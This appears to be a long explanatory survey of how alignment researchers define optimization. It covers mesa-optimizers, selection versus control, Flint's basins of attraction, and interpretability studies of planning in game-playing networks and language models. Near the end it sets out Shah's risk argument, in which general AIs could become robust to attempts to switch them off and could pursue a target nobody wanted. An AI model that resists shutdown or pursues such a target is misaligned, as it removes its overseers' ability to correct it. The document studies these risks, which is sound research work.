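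On this definition, the bottle cap is "optimized" but isn't an optimizer. The optimizer was the person who searched possible designs for one that would hold water. Similarly, training optimizes an image classifier to make few errors, but the finished classifier generally doesn't optimize anything. The optimizer is gradient descent, which searches for network weights that give a lower error.

A trained network could also run its own search, for example by predicting the results of several plans and choosing the one with the best prediction. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a "mesa-optimizer" and the training process that produced it the "base optimizer". The base objective is the standard training uses to select networks, and the mesa-objective is the standard the network uses to select its outputs. The two can differ, just as evolution selected humans for passing on their genes,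 but people who decide not to have children are pursuing other goals.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" also defines a "behavioral objective", which is the objective an ideal observer would infer from what a system does. Even a bottle cap has one, which is to behave exactly like a bottle cap, but we learn nothing from that. A mesa-objective is more informative because the system uses it to choose between possible outputs.

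In a 2021 conversation with Filan on the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger explained why he prefers to look at mechanism. Suppose we train a model on small mazes with a green arrow at every exit. A model that heads for exits and a model that heads for green arrows behave identically throughout training, but they will behave differently in a larger maze with the arrow in the middle. Filan objected that gradient descent mostly selects for behaviour, so behaviour might be easier to predict than internal structure. Hubinger agreed that it selects for behaviour, but replied that when several internal structures produce the same training behaviour, the outcome depends on which of them training tends to favour, and we can't study that without describing the structures.

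Hubinger and colleagues give a simple model of when training would favour search. Suppose an environment contains N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has P bits of optimization power to spend. It spends f(x) of them on producing a model that can do x bits of optimization for itself, and shares the rest among the situations. Each situation then receives

(P − f(x))/N + x bits.

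The model's own x bits aren't divided by N, because it can apply all of them to whichever situation it is in. If P is 10,000 and f(x) is x², then with 10 situations the best x is 5, and search contributes 5 of about 1,000 bits. With 100 situations, the best x is 50, and search contributes 50 of 125 bits. With 200, the best choice is to put all of P into search. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, and it gives no reason to expect search in any particular network. But it explains why they expected search in varied environments and saw no need for it in noughts and crosses, where a few fixed rules give perfect play.

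### Is the definition too narrow?

Humans are the standard example of a mesa-optimizer, but Matthew Barnett argued in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* that they clearly fail the definition, because most of their optimizing is implicit. Presumably no part of the brain stores a function that a person then tries to maximize.

Barnett's other example is a small neural network in a toy world of keys and chests. It does no explicit search, but it learns to go to the nearest key, so it behaves just like a maximizer of keys. If its designers wanted it to open chests, it has learned the wrong objective without being a mesa-optimizer. Barnett therefore preferred to talk about "malign generalization", in which a system's skills carry over to new surroundings but its intended objective doesn't.

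Mikulik, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, was sympathetic and thought it a shame that the paper had tied the difference between the two objectives so closely to optimizers. That difference requires only that a system's goal can be distinct from the standard that selected the system. Another participant replied that the definition only has to explain part of a system's behaviour to be useful, so a human who sometimes plans explicitly would fit the definition closely enough. But the choice of definition affects which remedies people try, and a method that finds and removes search procedures would leave the key-seeking network untouched.

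The 2019 paper already includes a version of this doubt in a footnote. The main danger it describes is a system that pushes consistently towards something unsafe, and the footnote states that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

### Selection and control

Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) argues that the definition covers one kind of optimization, selection, and leaves out another, control. In selection, a process tries many options and outputs one. Demski's main example is simulated annealing, which constructs a candidate, such as a set of weights for a neural network, evaluates it, and then tries another. It can return to any option, earlier attempts don't change what an option is worth, and only the final output matters. In control, a system acts along a single path. For example, a heat-seeking missile uses its sensors to adjust its course during its only flight.

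The difference between selection and control affects the measures of optimization in bits. A selection process has a list of options and a scoring rule, so we can compare its output with a random pick from the list. For a controller, we have to imagine the paths it didn't take, which raises the disputes about baselines again.

A thermostat is a controller that stores a target temperature and corrects departures from it without comparing options. A guided missile may also have a simple model of where its target is, and calculate its course by formula rather than by search. Plants achieve complicated things in complicated surroundings without an obvious target stored anywhere. A chess program is also a controller, because it can play each game only once, but it searches through many possible moves before choosing one. Demski calls this kind of search the best known way to make a powerful controller,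 though he thinks systems start to resemble agents before they reach this stage.

| System | Compares options? | Explicit objective? | Optimizer by the 2019 definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | No | Yes | No |
| Missile steering by formula | No | Yes | No |
| Simulated annealing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chess program with tree search | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Planner A, reading a note | No | No | No |
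| Planner B | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Demski tried to make the distinction between selection and control exact but didn't succeed. Perfect feedback on each option can't be what defines selection, because gradient descent is selection and often has noisy feedback, while a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. Natural selection is a problem for the proposal that only the final result counts in selection, while every step counts in control, because it is plainly selection but also has to work as it goes along. Demski ends by suggesting that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system. We can judge a chess program as a selector by how good its chosen moves are according to its own model of the game, and as a controller by whether it wins.

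Demski thinks Skalse's solver and world-changer differ in the same way. Commenting on *Two senses of "optimizer"*, Hubinger proposed reserving "optimizer" for a system that runs a search and "agent" for one that searches over its own possible actions. A commenter asked whether such an agent is just a special kind of solver. If so, the commenter thought, the definition is not close to what we want from "consequentialist", one of Skalse's suggested names for a system that pushes the world in some direction. A thermostat would be neither an optimizer nor an agent under Hubinger's definitions, even though it reliably changes the temperature of a room.

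### Computing an answer or recalling one

A system that doesn't search can still benefit from work done earlier. Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* distinguishes direct optimizers from amortised ones. In each situation s, a direct optimizer computes afresh the argmax over actions a of some value u(s, a), as a chess program does when it builds a tree of possible moves. An amortised optimizer uses a function f that training has fitted to many earlier problems and their solutions. Given a new s, it outputs f(s). Training takes a lot of computation but each later use takes little, so the computation done in training is spread, or "amortised", over many uses.

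Direct and amortised optimizers also improve differently. A tree-search program can become arbitrarily good at chess with only the rules and enough computing power, while an amortised player would have to train on millions of games. With unlimited computing power, a direct optimizer finds the best solution to the problem, whereas an amortised one finds the best summary of the solutions in its data, and those may not include the best solution.

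Many systems combine search with learned responses. AlphaGo, the Go program, uses learned estimates to decide which branches of its search tree to explore. Millidge cites evidence from cognitive science that people act from habit when a task is familiar or they are distracted, and plan when it is new and they have energy to spare. This partly answers Barnett's objection about humans, since the same person can search at some times and act from habit at others. But planning ahead doesn't show that a person has an explicit objective function, so part of the objection remains.

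In these terms, planner A's note is an extreme case of amortisation because it stores one answer to one problem. The question about mesa-optimizers becomes whether training an amortised system can produce a direct optimizer inside it. Millidge thought that the usual design of neural networks made this difficult, because the input passes through a fixed number of layers with no loops and no built-in way to branch. A language model can, however, write down intermediate results and read them back.

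### Goals without scores

Richard Ngo's *On Goal-Models* (February 2026) questions the other half of the definition, the objective that scores options. Ngo proposes that intelligent agents have "goal-models", which are like models of the world but represent how the agent wants the world to be. He describes utility functions as "global but shallow" because they assign a number to any state of the world, usually from a few simple features. He describes goal-models as "local but deep". For example, an architect may have a detailed idea of a great cathedral, including how its parts fit together, and keep working towards it without being able to score every possible cathedral or say which gamble between two flawed ones would be better.

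Ngo connects this with control. A rocket locked on to a target checks whether it is on course and corrects, without calculating how bad it would be to miss by a given distance in each direction. This kind of steering works best near the goal. A chief executive can keep a company on course, but a schoolchild who wants to become a chief executive first has to choose between possible careers. Ngo suggests that when people select a plan and then use control to carry it out, their standards for selecting it may themselves come from a further control process, in which they adjust their lives to fit their idea of who they are.

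A commenter disputed the schoolchild example, arguing that the child will have only one career, so choosing it in advance is still control in Demski's sense. The commenter's example of something closer to selection is a dancer who learns six dances, performs them all for a coach and keeps the one the coach likes best.

Another commenter described the decision transformer, a working system with something like a goal-model. It learns to predict sequences of play, including how they end. To make it act, we specify a win as the ending and have it predict the next action. It has no utility or reward function. It plays reasonably well but doesn't reliably choose the action most likely to lead to a win. Ngo calls his idea inchoate, and nobody has yet derived a test for optimizers from it. If he is right about people, though, requiring an explicit scoring function excludes much of what we normally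 call pursuing a goal.

### Tests on game-playing networks

Researchers can now use experiments to help determine whether trained networks search. Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess engine, normally combines a neural network with a tree search that programmers wrote. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the part of the network that proposes moves, with the tree search removed. This part alone reaches a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

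They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the network solved but a weaker version didn't. For each puzzle they made a slightly altered board, for instance with one piece added. They then ran the network on the original board, but replaced its internal activity for a single square with the activity from the altered board. If the network then gave the right move a much lower probability, it had been using information stored at that square.

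Apart from the altered square and the square where the immediate move lands, only the square where the player's following move would land stood out. Replacing the activity there in layer 10 of the 15 cut the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The largest effect from any of the other 61 squares averaged only 0.55. A simple classifier could also identify the player's following move from the network's activity with 92 per cent accuracy.

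This is good evidence of looking ahead along one line of play. Search under the 2019 definition also requires comparing lines, which Jenner and colleagues didn't test. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) later reported that the network considers several possible sequences of moves and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How it looks ahead varies greatly with the position.

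Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that the network can look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. They converted the activity at each layer into a choice of move and found 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer's move was the solution but the final output was not, even though the signs of look-ahead were still present. In 68.3 per cent of these cases the network played a quiet move instead, often in place of a sacrifice. When the researchers pushed the network's activity away from its tendency towards safe play, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles.

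The network has a second output that estimates who will win. In 97.0 per cent of the same puzzles, this output gave the player a better chance after the right move than after the move the network chose. So the designers built something very like an explicit objective into the network, but it doesn't reliably determine the proposed move. Finding a search and a scoring function in the same network isn't enough to show that the search uses the score.

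The strongest evidence of planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent with no built-in model of the game. Under the paper's definition, an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

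The researchers trained classifiers to read, for each square, which way the agent would next step onto it and which way it would next push a box off it. Together these predictions formed routes across the board. When they made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, the routes became more accurate, as we would expect if it were using the time to search. The routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time.

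To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long route, then altered the agent's activity so that it represented the long one. Altering the final layer this way made the agent walk the long route in 98.8 per cent of trials, compared with 27.8 per cent for random alterations of similar size. When the agent had to push a box instead, it took the long route in 80.6 per cent of trials, compared with 4.1 per cent for random alterations.

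The evidence that the agent evaluates plans is weaker. It consists mainly of examples in which the agent abandons a blocked or clumsy route for a better one. A search with an objective would do this, but so would a procedure that extends routes and drops those that hit a wall. Bush and colleagues didn't find a place where the agent stores a score for each plan. Their results are strong evidence that the agent searches, but they don't settle whether it has an explicit objective.

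### Tests on language models

Planning is harder to identify in language models because there is no board on which to look for it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for planning that a model doesn't write out. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to produce that word, and the same representation must cause it to produce earlier words that lead up to it. Predicting the later word from the model's internal activity isn't enough to show planning, because a classifier could also do this for a model that always prints the same word without planning.

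The researchers tested versions of the open model Qwen-3 with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to produce "a" or "an" before "accountant". All the versions did well on cases that needed "a", the more common word, but only the largest reliably produced "an" when needed. Inside that model, features representing "accountant" were active before the article appeared. When the researchers switched such features off, "an" became less likely. When they made the features five times stronger in cases that models had got wrong, "an" became much more likely.

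Rhyming couplets require planning further ahead. Earlier work on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku found that the model represented "rabbit" in advance and shaped a whole line to end with it. Qwen-3 planned less. Given 985 opening lines, the 14-billion-parameter version found a rhyme about 60 per cent of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened the features for a different rhyme, the larger versions switched to it in about 40 per cent of cases, but they did little to prepare for it in the words leading up to it. With the same features still strengthened, a model produced the new rhyme just as often after the original wording as after the changed wording.

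Meeting both conditions doesn't amount to search. A representation of "accountant" that leads the model to write "an" is a target that affects the steps towards it, as in Ngo's goal-models, but the test doesn't show that the model compares "accountant" with other words by a stored standard. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) also distinguishes information present in a model from information the model uses. It finds that a distinct place for planning forms only at some scales and in some architectures, and that a model can represent plenty of information suitable for planning without forming such a place.

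A model's written plan is poor evidence that it searches, even though the steps are in plain view. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning on board games. In one game, the model wrote out a conditional plan in which a certain move would force the opponent to block, and so lead to a win. The move was optimal, but the model had miscounted the pieces, and the square where the opponent was meant to block was already occupied. Under the usual rules of noughts and crosses, the position was lost whichever of the two remaining squares the model chose, so choosing an optimal move took no skill. In another game, the model claimed that only one square was empty when six were, and again moved optimally. These examples don't show that the model never searches.

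Millidge's doubt about fixed layers now looks weaker, at least in theory. According to *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026), a transformer, the usual design for language models, can carry out a depth-first search, which follows one branch as far as it goes before trying another. With k layers, the construction looks ahead 1 + 2^(k−3) steps, which is 9 steps for six layers and 129 for ten. Training by gradient descent can produce this construction, given suitable step-by-step examples. Whether ordinary training on text does so is a separate question.

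### Poor searchers and excellent reflexes

The 2019 definition doesn't depend on results, so even a bad search qualifies. Planner B passes and planner A, with its note, fails. A planner that examined all 1,024 plans, misread every map and sent out the worst plan would pass. In chess, a beginner's program that tries every legal move and keeps the one that wins the most material passes. A network that chose its moves by reflex, without searching, would fail even if it beat that program in every game.

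The definition is therefore a poor guide to which system will prevail. Its defenders use it to predict how a system will behave in situations that its training didn't cover. Hubinger and colleagues expect a system that searches to adapt at once, because it can compare the new options by its old objective, whereas a system without search relies on habits that may no longer fit. The chess puzzles complicate this prediction, because the network had worked out the solution but its habits still determined the move.

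The definition can also classify two systems differently even if they behave identically everywhere. Suppose two agents use tables to choose directions and always make the same turns. For a given junction, the first agent's table lists "left". The second agent's table lists "left 3, right 1", and the agent takes the direction with the larger number. Hubinger and colleagues hold that a model that simply stores the correct output for every input can never be a mesa-optimizer, which excludes the first agent. The second arguably qualifies because it does the same very small search as Skalse's lookup-table agent.

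## The view that an optimizing system returns to its target

We often can't see whether a system searches, but we can disturb it and watch what happens. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint uses this idea to define an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from any starting point in a larger set, the "basin of attraction", even when something disturbs it on the way. A configuration is the complete physical arrangement of the system at one moment.

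Flint applies the definition to whole systems and doesn't look for a separate optimizer inside them. On a building site, the system includes the builders, their food, the bricks and the blueprint. If someone knocks down a wall at night, the builders rebuild it the next day, and the site still ends up with the house in the blueprint. But if a disturbance destroys the bricks or the builders, the site will never contain that house.

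### A program that corrects itself

Flint's first example is a short program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent. It looks for the number x that makes (x² − 2)² as small as possible.

1. The program starts with an estimate, in this case 1.
2. It computes the slope of the objective at the estimate, which is 4x(x² − 2). At 1 the slope is −4.
3. It subtracts a thousandth of the slope from the estimate, which gives 1.004.
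4. It repeats the last two steps until the slope is almost zero. The next estimate is about 1.008, and after roughly 1,300 rounds the program settles at 1.41421356.

Suppose someone uses a debugger to overwrite the estimate with 5 while the program is running. The slope there is 460, so the next estimate is 4.54, the one after that is about 4.20, and later estimates return to 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone changed a central variable mid-run.

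Flint writes that the first estimate can be any number, but that isn't true of the code he prints. From 0 the slope is zero, so the program stops at once and returns 0. From −1 it settles on −1.414, the other square root of 2. From 20 it overshoots to about −11.8 and also ends at −1.414. From any start beyond about 22.4 in either direction, the estimates grow without limit. The example still works with a smaller basin, and Flint stresses that every basin has an edge. He says that an optimizing system "dies" when it crosses that edge, and he describes an existential catastrophe as life on Earth leaving its own basin.

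### Balls, trees and satellites

A ball in a valley is an optimizing system in this sense. It ends up at the bottom wherever we put it in the valley and however we push it while it rolls. But a barrier across the slope will stop it, and so will reshaping the ball into a cube. A robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over the barrier. Flint therefore counts the ball and robot together as a stronger optimizing system than the ball alone, and he treats optimizing as a matter of degree.

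A satellite fails the test because, if we nudge it into a slightly different orbit, it stays there rather than returning to the old one. Billiard balls in motion fail too, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest.

Whether the satellite counts as an optimizing system depends on which target we have in mind. In comments that a colleague posted under the essay, a staff member at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory pointed out that air resistance slowly brings a satellite down. If the target is wreckage on the Earth's surface, the satellite qualifies, like the ball in the valley. It also qualifies if the target is a particular orbit and the system includes thrusters that correct the satellite's course. Air resistance drives the satellite towards the wreckage target and disturbs its progress towards the orbit, while the thrusters do the reverse. We therefore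 have to specify both the target and the boundary of the system before we can apply the definition.

Flint's most unusual example is a tree in a sealed cube of soil and air, 100 metres on each side. The tree grows towards its full size from a seed or a sapling. It keeps growing if we move the soil about or cut off a branch, and it may sprout a new trunk if we cut the tree down at the base. The final shape varies, but every full-grown shape belongs to the target set. Yet no part of the tree does for it what the robot does for the ball. Natural selection explains how the tree came to exist, but it isn't inside the cube making this tree grow. The tree's DNA is inside the cube, but it does nothing without the rest of the cell, and changing it in one cell rarely affects the whole tree.

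Two of the three measures Flint uses to compare such systems are robustness and duality. Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb, and how large, without changing where it tends to go. Duality is how cleanly we can divide the system into a part that optimizes and a part that it acts on. When a robot moves a vase, the robot is the first part and the vase is the second, but we can't divide a tree this way.

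The third measure, retargetability, is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target while leaving it an optimizing system. Changing a few memory cells can make the robot take the vase somewhere else, and reversing a sign in its code might make it carry the ball to the highest point of the valley. No microscopic change makes a ball roll to a different place. The tree is in between, because giving it leaves of a different shape would require changing the genes in all its cells at once.

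The robot's memory also makes it fragile, because flipping one critical bit can disable it. Flint says that systems with high duality typically cope with changes to the world but not to themselves. A commenter objected that a well-built AI might survive a failed server or a damaged disk and still clearly be the part that optimizes. Flint agreed that duality is a poor test of whether a system contains something like an AI.

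A later forum proposal defined optimizers entirely by their retargetability. Something is an optimizer if, for a wide range of goals, we can describe a system that achieves the goal much more briefly as a modified version of that thing than from scratch. A human qualifies because we could describe many other optimizers as this human with different desires, while a toaster doesn't because its parts are of little use for anything except making toast. A commenter noted that a chess program full of chess-specific rules might not qualify either, which suggests that the definition covers only general-purpose optimizers.

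### The bottle cap and the liver again

Filan's bottle cap fails Flint's test because the water starts in the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. It also fails because nothing brings a water molecule back if we move it outside the bottle.

The Johns Hopkins commenter replied that Flint had chosen the basin himself. We could instead let it include every arrangement of the water inside and outside the bottle, a set much larger than the target. A bottle with an ordinary cap still fails, because the water outside doesn't return. But a bottle in a sealed room would pass if its cap let molecules in and never out, because molecules bouncing around the room would sooner or later hit the cap and end up inside. Flint's verdict on the ordinary cap therefore still holds, but because of his second reason. The first reason alone would also exclude the one-way cap if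 we drew its basin too narrowly.

Flint treats a person trying to earn money, together with the economy around them, as an optimizing system, and the person's liver as a necessary part of it. Asked whether the liver optimizes its owner's bank balance, Flint doesn't answer yes or no, and compares the question to asking whether a planet or its star is "doing the orbiting". Filan commented that he did think of the liver as an optimizer, since it reliably performs its tasks in the body. He had only meant to deny that it optimizes income, and a definition that applies only to whole systems doesn't help someone make that claim.

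### Altair's ordering of states

Altair also looks at whole systems that change over time, but he defines optimization as movement up an ordering of states rather than toward a target set. The ordering needn't be anyone's preference. Dovetail writes in *Order-theoretic optimization* that an optimizing system may have no optimizer, and so nobody to say which states are better. Dovetail hopes to prove theorems this general because a theorem with fewer assumptions is more likely to hold for real AI systems.

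An ordering is enough to show whether a system is moving up, but comparing the strength of two movements takes more, such as probabilities. Altair uses Yudkowsky's bits for this, and scores a change as the new state's bits minus the old state's. A dispatcher who replaces plan 128, which scores 3 bits, with plan 16, which scores 6, gains 3 bits. The reverse swap scores −3 bits, so sabotage shows up in this measure, while it barely shows up in Yudkowsky's bits for a single outcome.

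A target set is equivalent to an ordering with only two ranks, "in the target" and "outside it". In Altair's example of a rocket bringing samples back to Earth, every state with the samples safely home ranks high, and all other states are about equally bad. A rocket halfway home has not yet moved up the ordering, even if it is certain to arrive. Altair accepts this because he ranks states by what they are, not by what they will lead to.

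Altair's definition doesn't mention disturbance, and he treats robustness as a separate property to measure. This makes the definition easy to satisfy, because we can take whatever path a system followed, rank its later states above its earlier ones, and call the system a strong optimizer. Altair considers this problem important but solved. Flint requires the system to return to its target after a disturbance, which gives some protection against the problem, because a ranking invented to fit one path usually won't fit the path the system takes after we disturb it.

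### Tests in the Game of Life

In *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021), Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar chose Conway's Game of Life as a setting simple enough to define Flint's terms exactly. The game is played on an infinite grid of cells that are alive or dead. At each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three comes alive, and all other cells die or stay dead. The game has no built-in boundary between an agent and its surroundings, since both are patterns of cells.

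Krakovna and Kumar compare three well-known patterns with Flint's examples. A "block" is a square of four live cells that stays as it is, like the bottle cap. A "glider" travels across the grid and, like the satellite, doesn't recover its path after a collision. An "eater" destroys gliders that run into it and then returns to its shape, so the board ends up with only the eater on it, just as the valley ends up with the ball at the bottom. They count only the eater as an optimizing system.

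Formally, let p be a pattern, let c be a context, meaning the rest of the board, and let c(p) be the board formed by putting p into c. The pattern p is robust for a target P within a set of contexts C if, for every c in C, the board that starts as c(p) reaches P at some step. The basin of attraction of p for P is the largest set of contexts for which this holds. Disturbances are part of the starting board, which might, for instance, include a glider that will hit the pattern after a hundred steps.

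Under this definition, a pattern only has to reach the target and may leave it afterwards. Krakovna and Kumar considered requiring the pattern to stay there, and they note that the two versions are equivalent if boards never leave the target once they reach it.

The definition of retargetability builds on robustness. A pattern is retargetable for a set of goals if, within some fixed set of contexts, a small change can make it robust for any one of those goals. For example, a "glider gun" keeps producing gliders, and rotating it sends them into a different quarter of the board. A pattern that works as a general computer can compute a different result if we change its input.

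Retargetability may conflict with robustness. If a small change to a pattern can give it a new target, a stray glider might make that change. The computer pattern is retargetable through its input, so it isn't robust to contexts that alter the input. Krakovna and Kumar leave open how general this trade-off is.

They also leave open how to measure the size of a target, a set of contexts or a change, and what counts as an optimizing system depends on these sizes. Even a glider is robust for the target "a glider somewhere on the board" if the rest of the board is empty. To exclude it, we have to judge that the set of contexts is too small to be interesting. They first counted an empty board as an optimizing system because stray cells die out on it. They withdrew this after noticing that stray cells also die out in the empty space around any finite pattern, so every finite pattern would qualify.

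### Attractors and one-step solvers

Flint acknowledges that his concept is very close to that of an attractor, the standard mathematical term for a set of states that a changing system tends towards from many starting points. A commenter traced the idea to researchers in the 1950s who were inspired by Norbert Wiener's work on control and feedback and described purposeful behaviour as reliable convergence on a goal.

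Vanessa Kosoy argued in an assessment for the forum's *2020 Review* that the clause about disturbance adds nothing, because a disturbance that leaves the system in its basin only gives it another starting point. In the square-root program, overwriting the estimate with 5 has the same effect as starting from 5. Flint had written that he didn't know whether mathematicians study systems that converge in some respects but not others, and Kosoy replied that studying them is completely standard. She concluded that the essay's value has to come from its applications. She is right about the definition, but the mathematics of attractors doesn't by itself settle how to treat the liver or the bottle cap.

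Another objection is that optimization problems don't mention time. One commenter asked why a program that solves such a problem in one step shouldn't count as an optimizer. For example, a program can minimize (x − 3)² by deriving the slope, 2(x − 3), setting it to zero and solving for x = 3. It has no estimate that moves towards 3 or that would return towards it if we interfered.

One reply is that computers often use loops when they compute such formulas, for instance to find the square root in the quadratic formula. The commenter answered that these loops converge on the answers to subproblems, but the program as a whole still doesn't converge on the answer to the full problem. This could matter for AI, because aligning the parts of a system that solve subproblems might not align the whole system.

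Another commenter suggested extending the definition to cover one-step solvers, which rely entirely on an internal model instead of trying things out. But if the model is wrong, a one-step solver has no way to correct the result. A defender of Flint's definition can therefore deliberately exclude these solvers, though the definition then differs from how programmers use "optimizer".

### How small must the target be?

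Flint requires the target set to be small compared with the basin but gives no threshold. He says the universe as a whole does not qualify, or is at most an extremely weak optimizing system, because although it is moving towards maximum disorder, almost all of its possible configurations are already near maximum disorder. The Johns Hopkins commenter drew the opposite conclusion and would call any system a strong optimizer if it gets nearly everything in its basin into the target.

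A basin can also be made larger without changing what the system does. One commenter gave the example of a program that only sets a variable to 0. The target is one of 256 possible values if the variable has 8 bits, and one of about 18 billion billion if it has 64. The commenter suggested using the simplest description of the system, but doubted that two observers would always agree on one. Another commenter pointed out that a metal bar evens out its own temperature from almost any starting distribution, so it also meets the definition.

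Another objection is that no closed system meets the definition at the level of atoms. As a mushroom grows in a sealed box of soil and air, disorder in the box increases, so there are far more ways to arrange the atoms into a box with a grown mushroom than into the soil it grew from. The target is then larger than the set of starting points. To handle eventual decay, Flint suggests assuming an outside power source or judging a system only up to a set time, but neither change affects this count. We can instead count coarse descriptions, such as "a full-grown mushroom", but the size of the target then depends on which descriptions we find natural.

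### Kosoy's learning criterion

Kosoy's main objection is that Flint's definition leaves out learning. She proposes that agency is optimization plus learning. An agent can steer any of a class of possible worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which of them it is in. A ball, by contrast, can only reach the bottom of the valley it is in, and only if no barrier blocks it.

She thinks the omission matters because Flint says optimizing systems deserve special attention for their potential to reshape the world. If the definition doesn't require learning, the dangers in this class would include pandemics, since bacteria optimize for infection, and runaway global warming, which need very different solutions from AI. She also asked for an example of an AI system that optimizes without being an agent, because Flint's example is a tree.

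Flint conceded part of this when a commenter asked about a black hole added to the middle of a galaxy. He said that it would count as an optimizing system and that his definition isn't yet a good definition of agency. Altair, who distinguishes optimization from agency, expects the really dangerous AIs to be agents, but he wants to understand optimization first because agents are a special case of it. If the two are distinguished this way, Kosoy's objection is a reason not to draw conclusions about AI risk from the word "optimizing" alone, but it doesn't refute the definition of optimization.

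Her criterion also needs a threshold. A population of bacteria can evolve to infect hosts it has never encountered, so we would have to say how varied the possible worlds must be, and how fast a system must adapt to them, before it counts as learning.

### Nearly the best

A target set only divides configurations into those inside it and those outside, so it can't express that one outcome is nearly as good as another. Kosoy contrasts this with utility functions, which allow every gradation. Flint's own example of a person trying to earn money also fits poorly. He notes that such a person has no final target, because any bank balance could be higher.

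A commenter raised the same problem using the example of a traveller who wants to go as fast as possible, and suggested replacing the target set with a utility function that tends to rise despite disturbances. Flint worried that every system would then count as optimizing, since we can always find some ranking that its behaviour climbs. The commenter offered the counterexample of a rock in a box in an otherwise empty universe. If we move the rock out of the box, nothing else happens, so only a ranking that ranks everything equally would make this look like optimizing. Flint came to think that a definition based on a ranking was possible, but that it would need a measure of how tightly the system's path is constrained, which he didn't have.

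A commenter also thought that Flint's terms could express mild optimization, in which an AI settles for a good enough configuration instead of the best. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that expressing it would take a continuous notion of goodness, such as a utility function. The commenter answered that an ordinary maximizer's target is the set of configurations with the highest score, while a mild optimizer's target is the much larger set that scores well enough. Shah objected that this treats the target as something built into the AI, when Flint's framework is meant to describe only what systems do.

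The commenter then proposed a compromise in which an AI reliably optimizes a utility function if it reliably moves into highly rated configurations, and we can choose how large a neighbourhood around the optimum to consider. An AI that maximizes the number of dogs could then still count as an optimizer if it sometimes ended up one dog short. For a tolerance ε, the target is the set of configurations x with u(x) ≥ u_max − ε, where u_max is the highest possible utility.

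Whether this helps depends on the utilities. Suppose each delivery plan is worth one unit less than the plan above it. A tolerance of 15 then gives a target of the best 16 plans, which is small compared with 1,024 and includes B's usual plan. But if plan 1 is worth 1,000 and every other plan about 1, any tolerance large enough to include plan 16 also includes nearly all the others, so the target is almost as large as the basin and landing in it shows nothing. We could instead define the neighbourhood by rank, as the best 16 plans, but we would lose the information about utility that the tolerance was meant to supply.

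### Testing the four planners

To apply Flint's test, we have to know what each of the planners A to D would do after a disturbance, such as a bridge closing, and not only which plans they chose on one morning.

| Planner | What we need to know | Result that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| A | Whether it compares plans or reads a note | It finds the new best plan |
| B | How much time the disturbance costs it | It still ends among the best few plans |
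| C | Which quantity it returns to | It finds the shortest route still open |
| D | Whether it works out the best 64 again | It picks one of the new best 64 |

If A reads a note, it fails because it keeps sending the vans towards the closed bridge. The drivers may still be part of an optimizing system. If they correct every wrong turn, the whole company reliably completes whatever route the note specifies, and we can give it a new target by rewriting one line.

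Even if A compares all the plans, the result depends on the disturbance. Suppose A goes through the list once and remembers the best plan so far. If someone overwrites that memory after A has passed plan 1, A never finds plan 1 again and ends with a worse plan. The square-root program would recover from the same kind of interference, and so would A if it went through the list a second time.

B can count as an optimizing system with the best 16 plans as its target, provided it still reaches one of them when a disturbance uses up some of its time. D can count with the best 64 as its target, just as a tree can grow into any of many full-grown shapes. D does as well as A on that target, because the definition doesn't rank the plans within it. So an agent that settles for less than the best can still fully meet the definition, with a larger target. C can count with the shortest route as its target,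 regardless of what that route is worth to the company.

In practice we can test only a few disturbances. Dovetail acknowledges in *Defining optimization* that a formal definition might not let anyone determine whether a given system is optimizing. It is therefore also looking for practical methods, perhaps based on approximations, to detect optimization and estimate its strength, robustness and target.

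### Shah's arguments about AI risk

Shah used Flint's definition to rebuild several arguments about AI without mentioning search or an internal objective. He defines a task as an environment together with a target set. A system solves the task if adding it to the environment makes the combined system an optimizing system for that target. Its performance is how quickly and robustly the combined system reaches the target, and its generality depends on how many different tasks it can solve and how well.

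An "optimizing AI" is then a computer program that solves at least one interesting task, such as building a chair. Shah pointed out that this definition is too broad, because accounting software and an accountant together form an optimizing system for correct accounts. He suggested requiring the combined system to be robust to changes in what the human does.

According to the argument for risk, people will use optimizing AIs for more economically valuable tasks as the AIs become more general. The AIs will also become robust to more disturbances, which could include attempts to switch them off. We might therefore end up with AIs that form strong optimizing systems for a target that nobody wanted. This argument doesn't require the AI to maximize expected utility, which Shah treats as just one possible design.

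Shah rebuilt the argument about mesa-optimizers in a similar way. Deep learning needs so much data that it can't reach human performance by training on every task separately. If it does produce an AI as general as a human, training must have created a new system that can solve new tasks. A commenter imagined a large model joined to an interface that consults it, where neither part solves tasks alone. Shah replied that he meant the whole system, and that he doesn't like the 2019 definition, which requires search. He saw it as an advantage that his version doesn't rely on search or a mesa-objective, though as a result it doesn't predict which target the AI will pursue.

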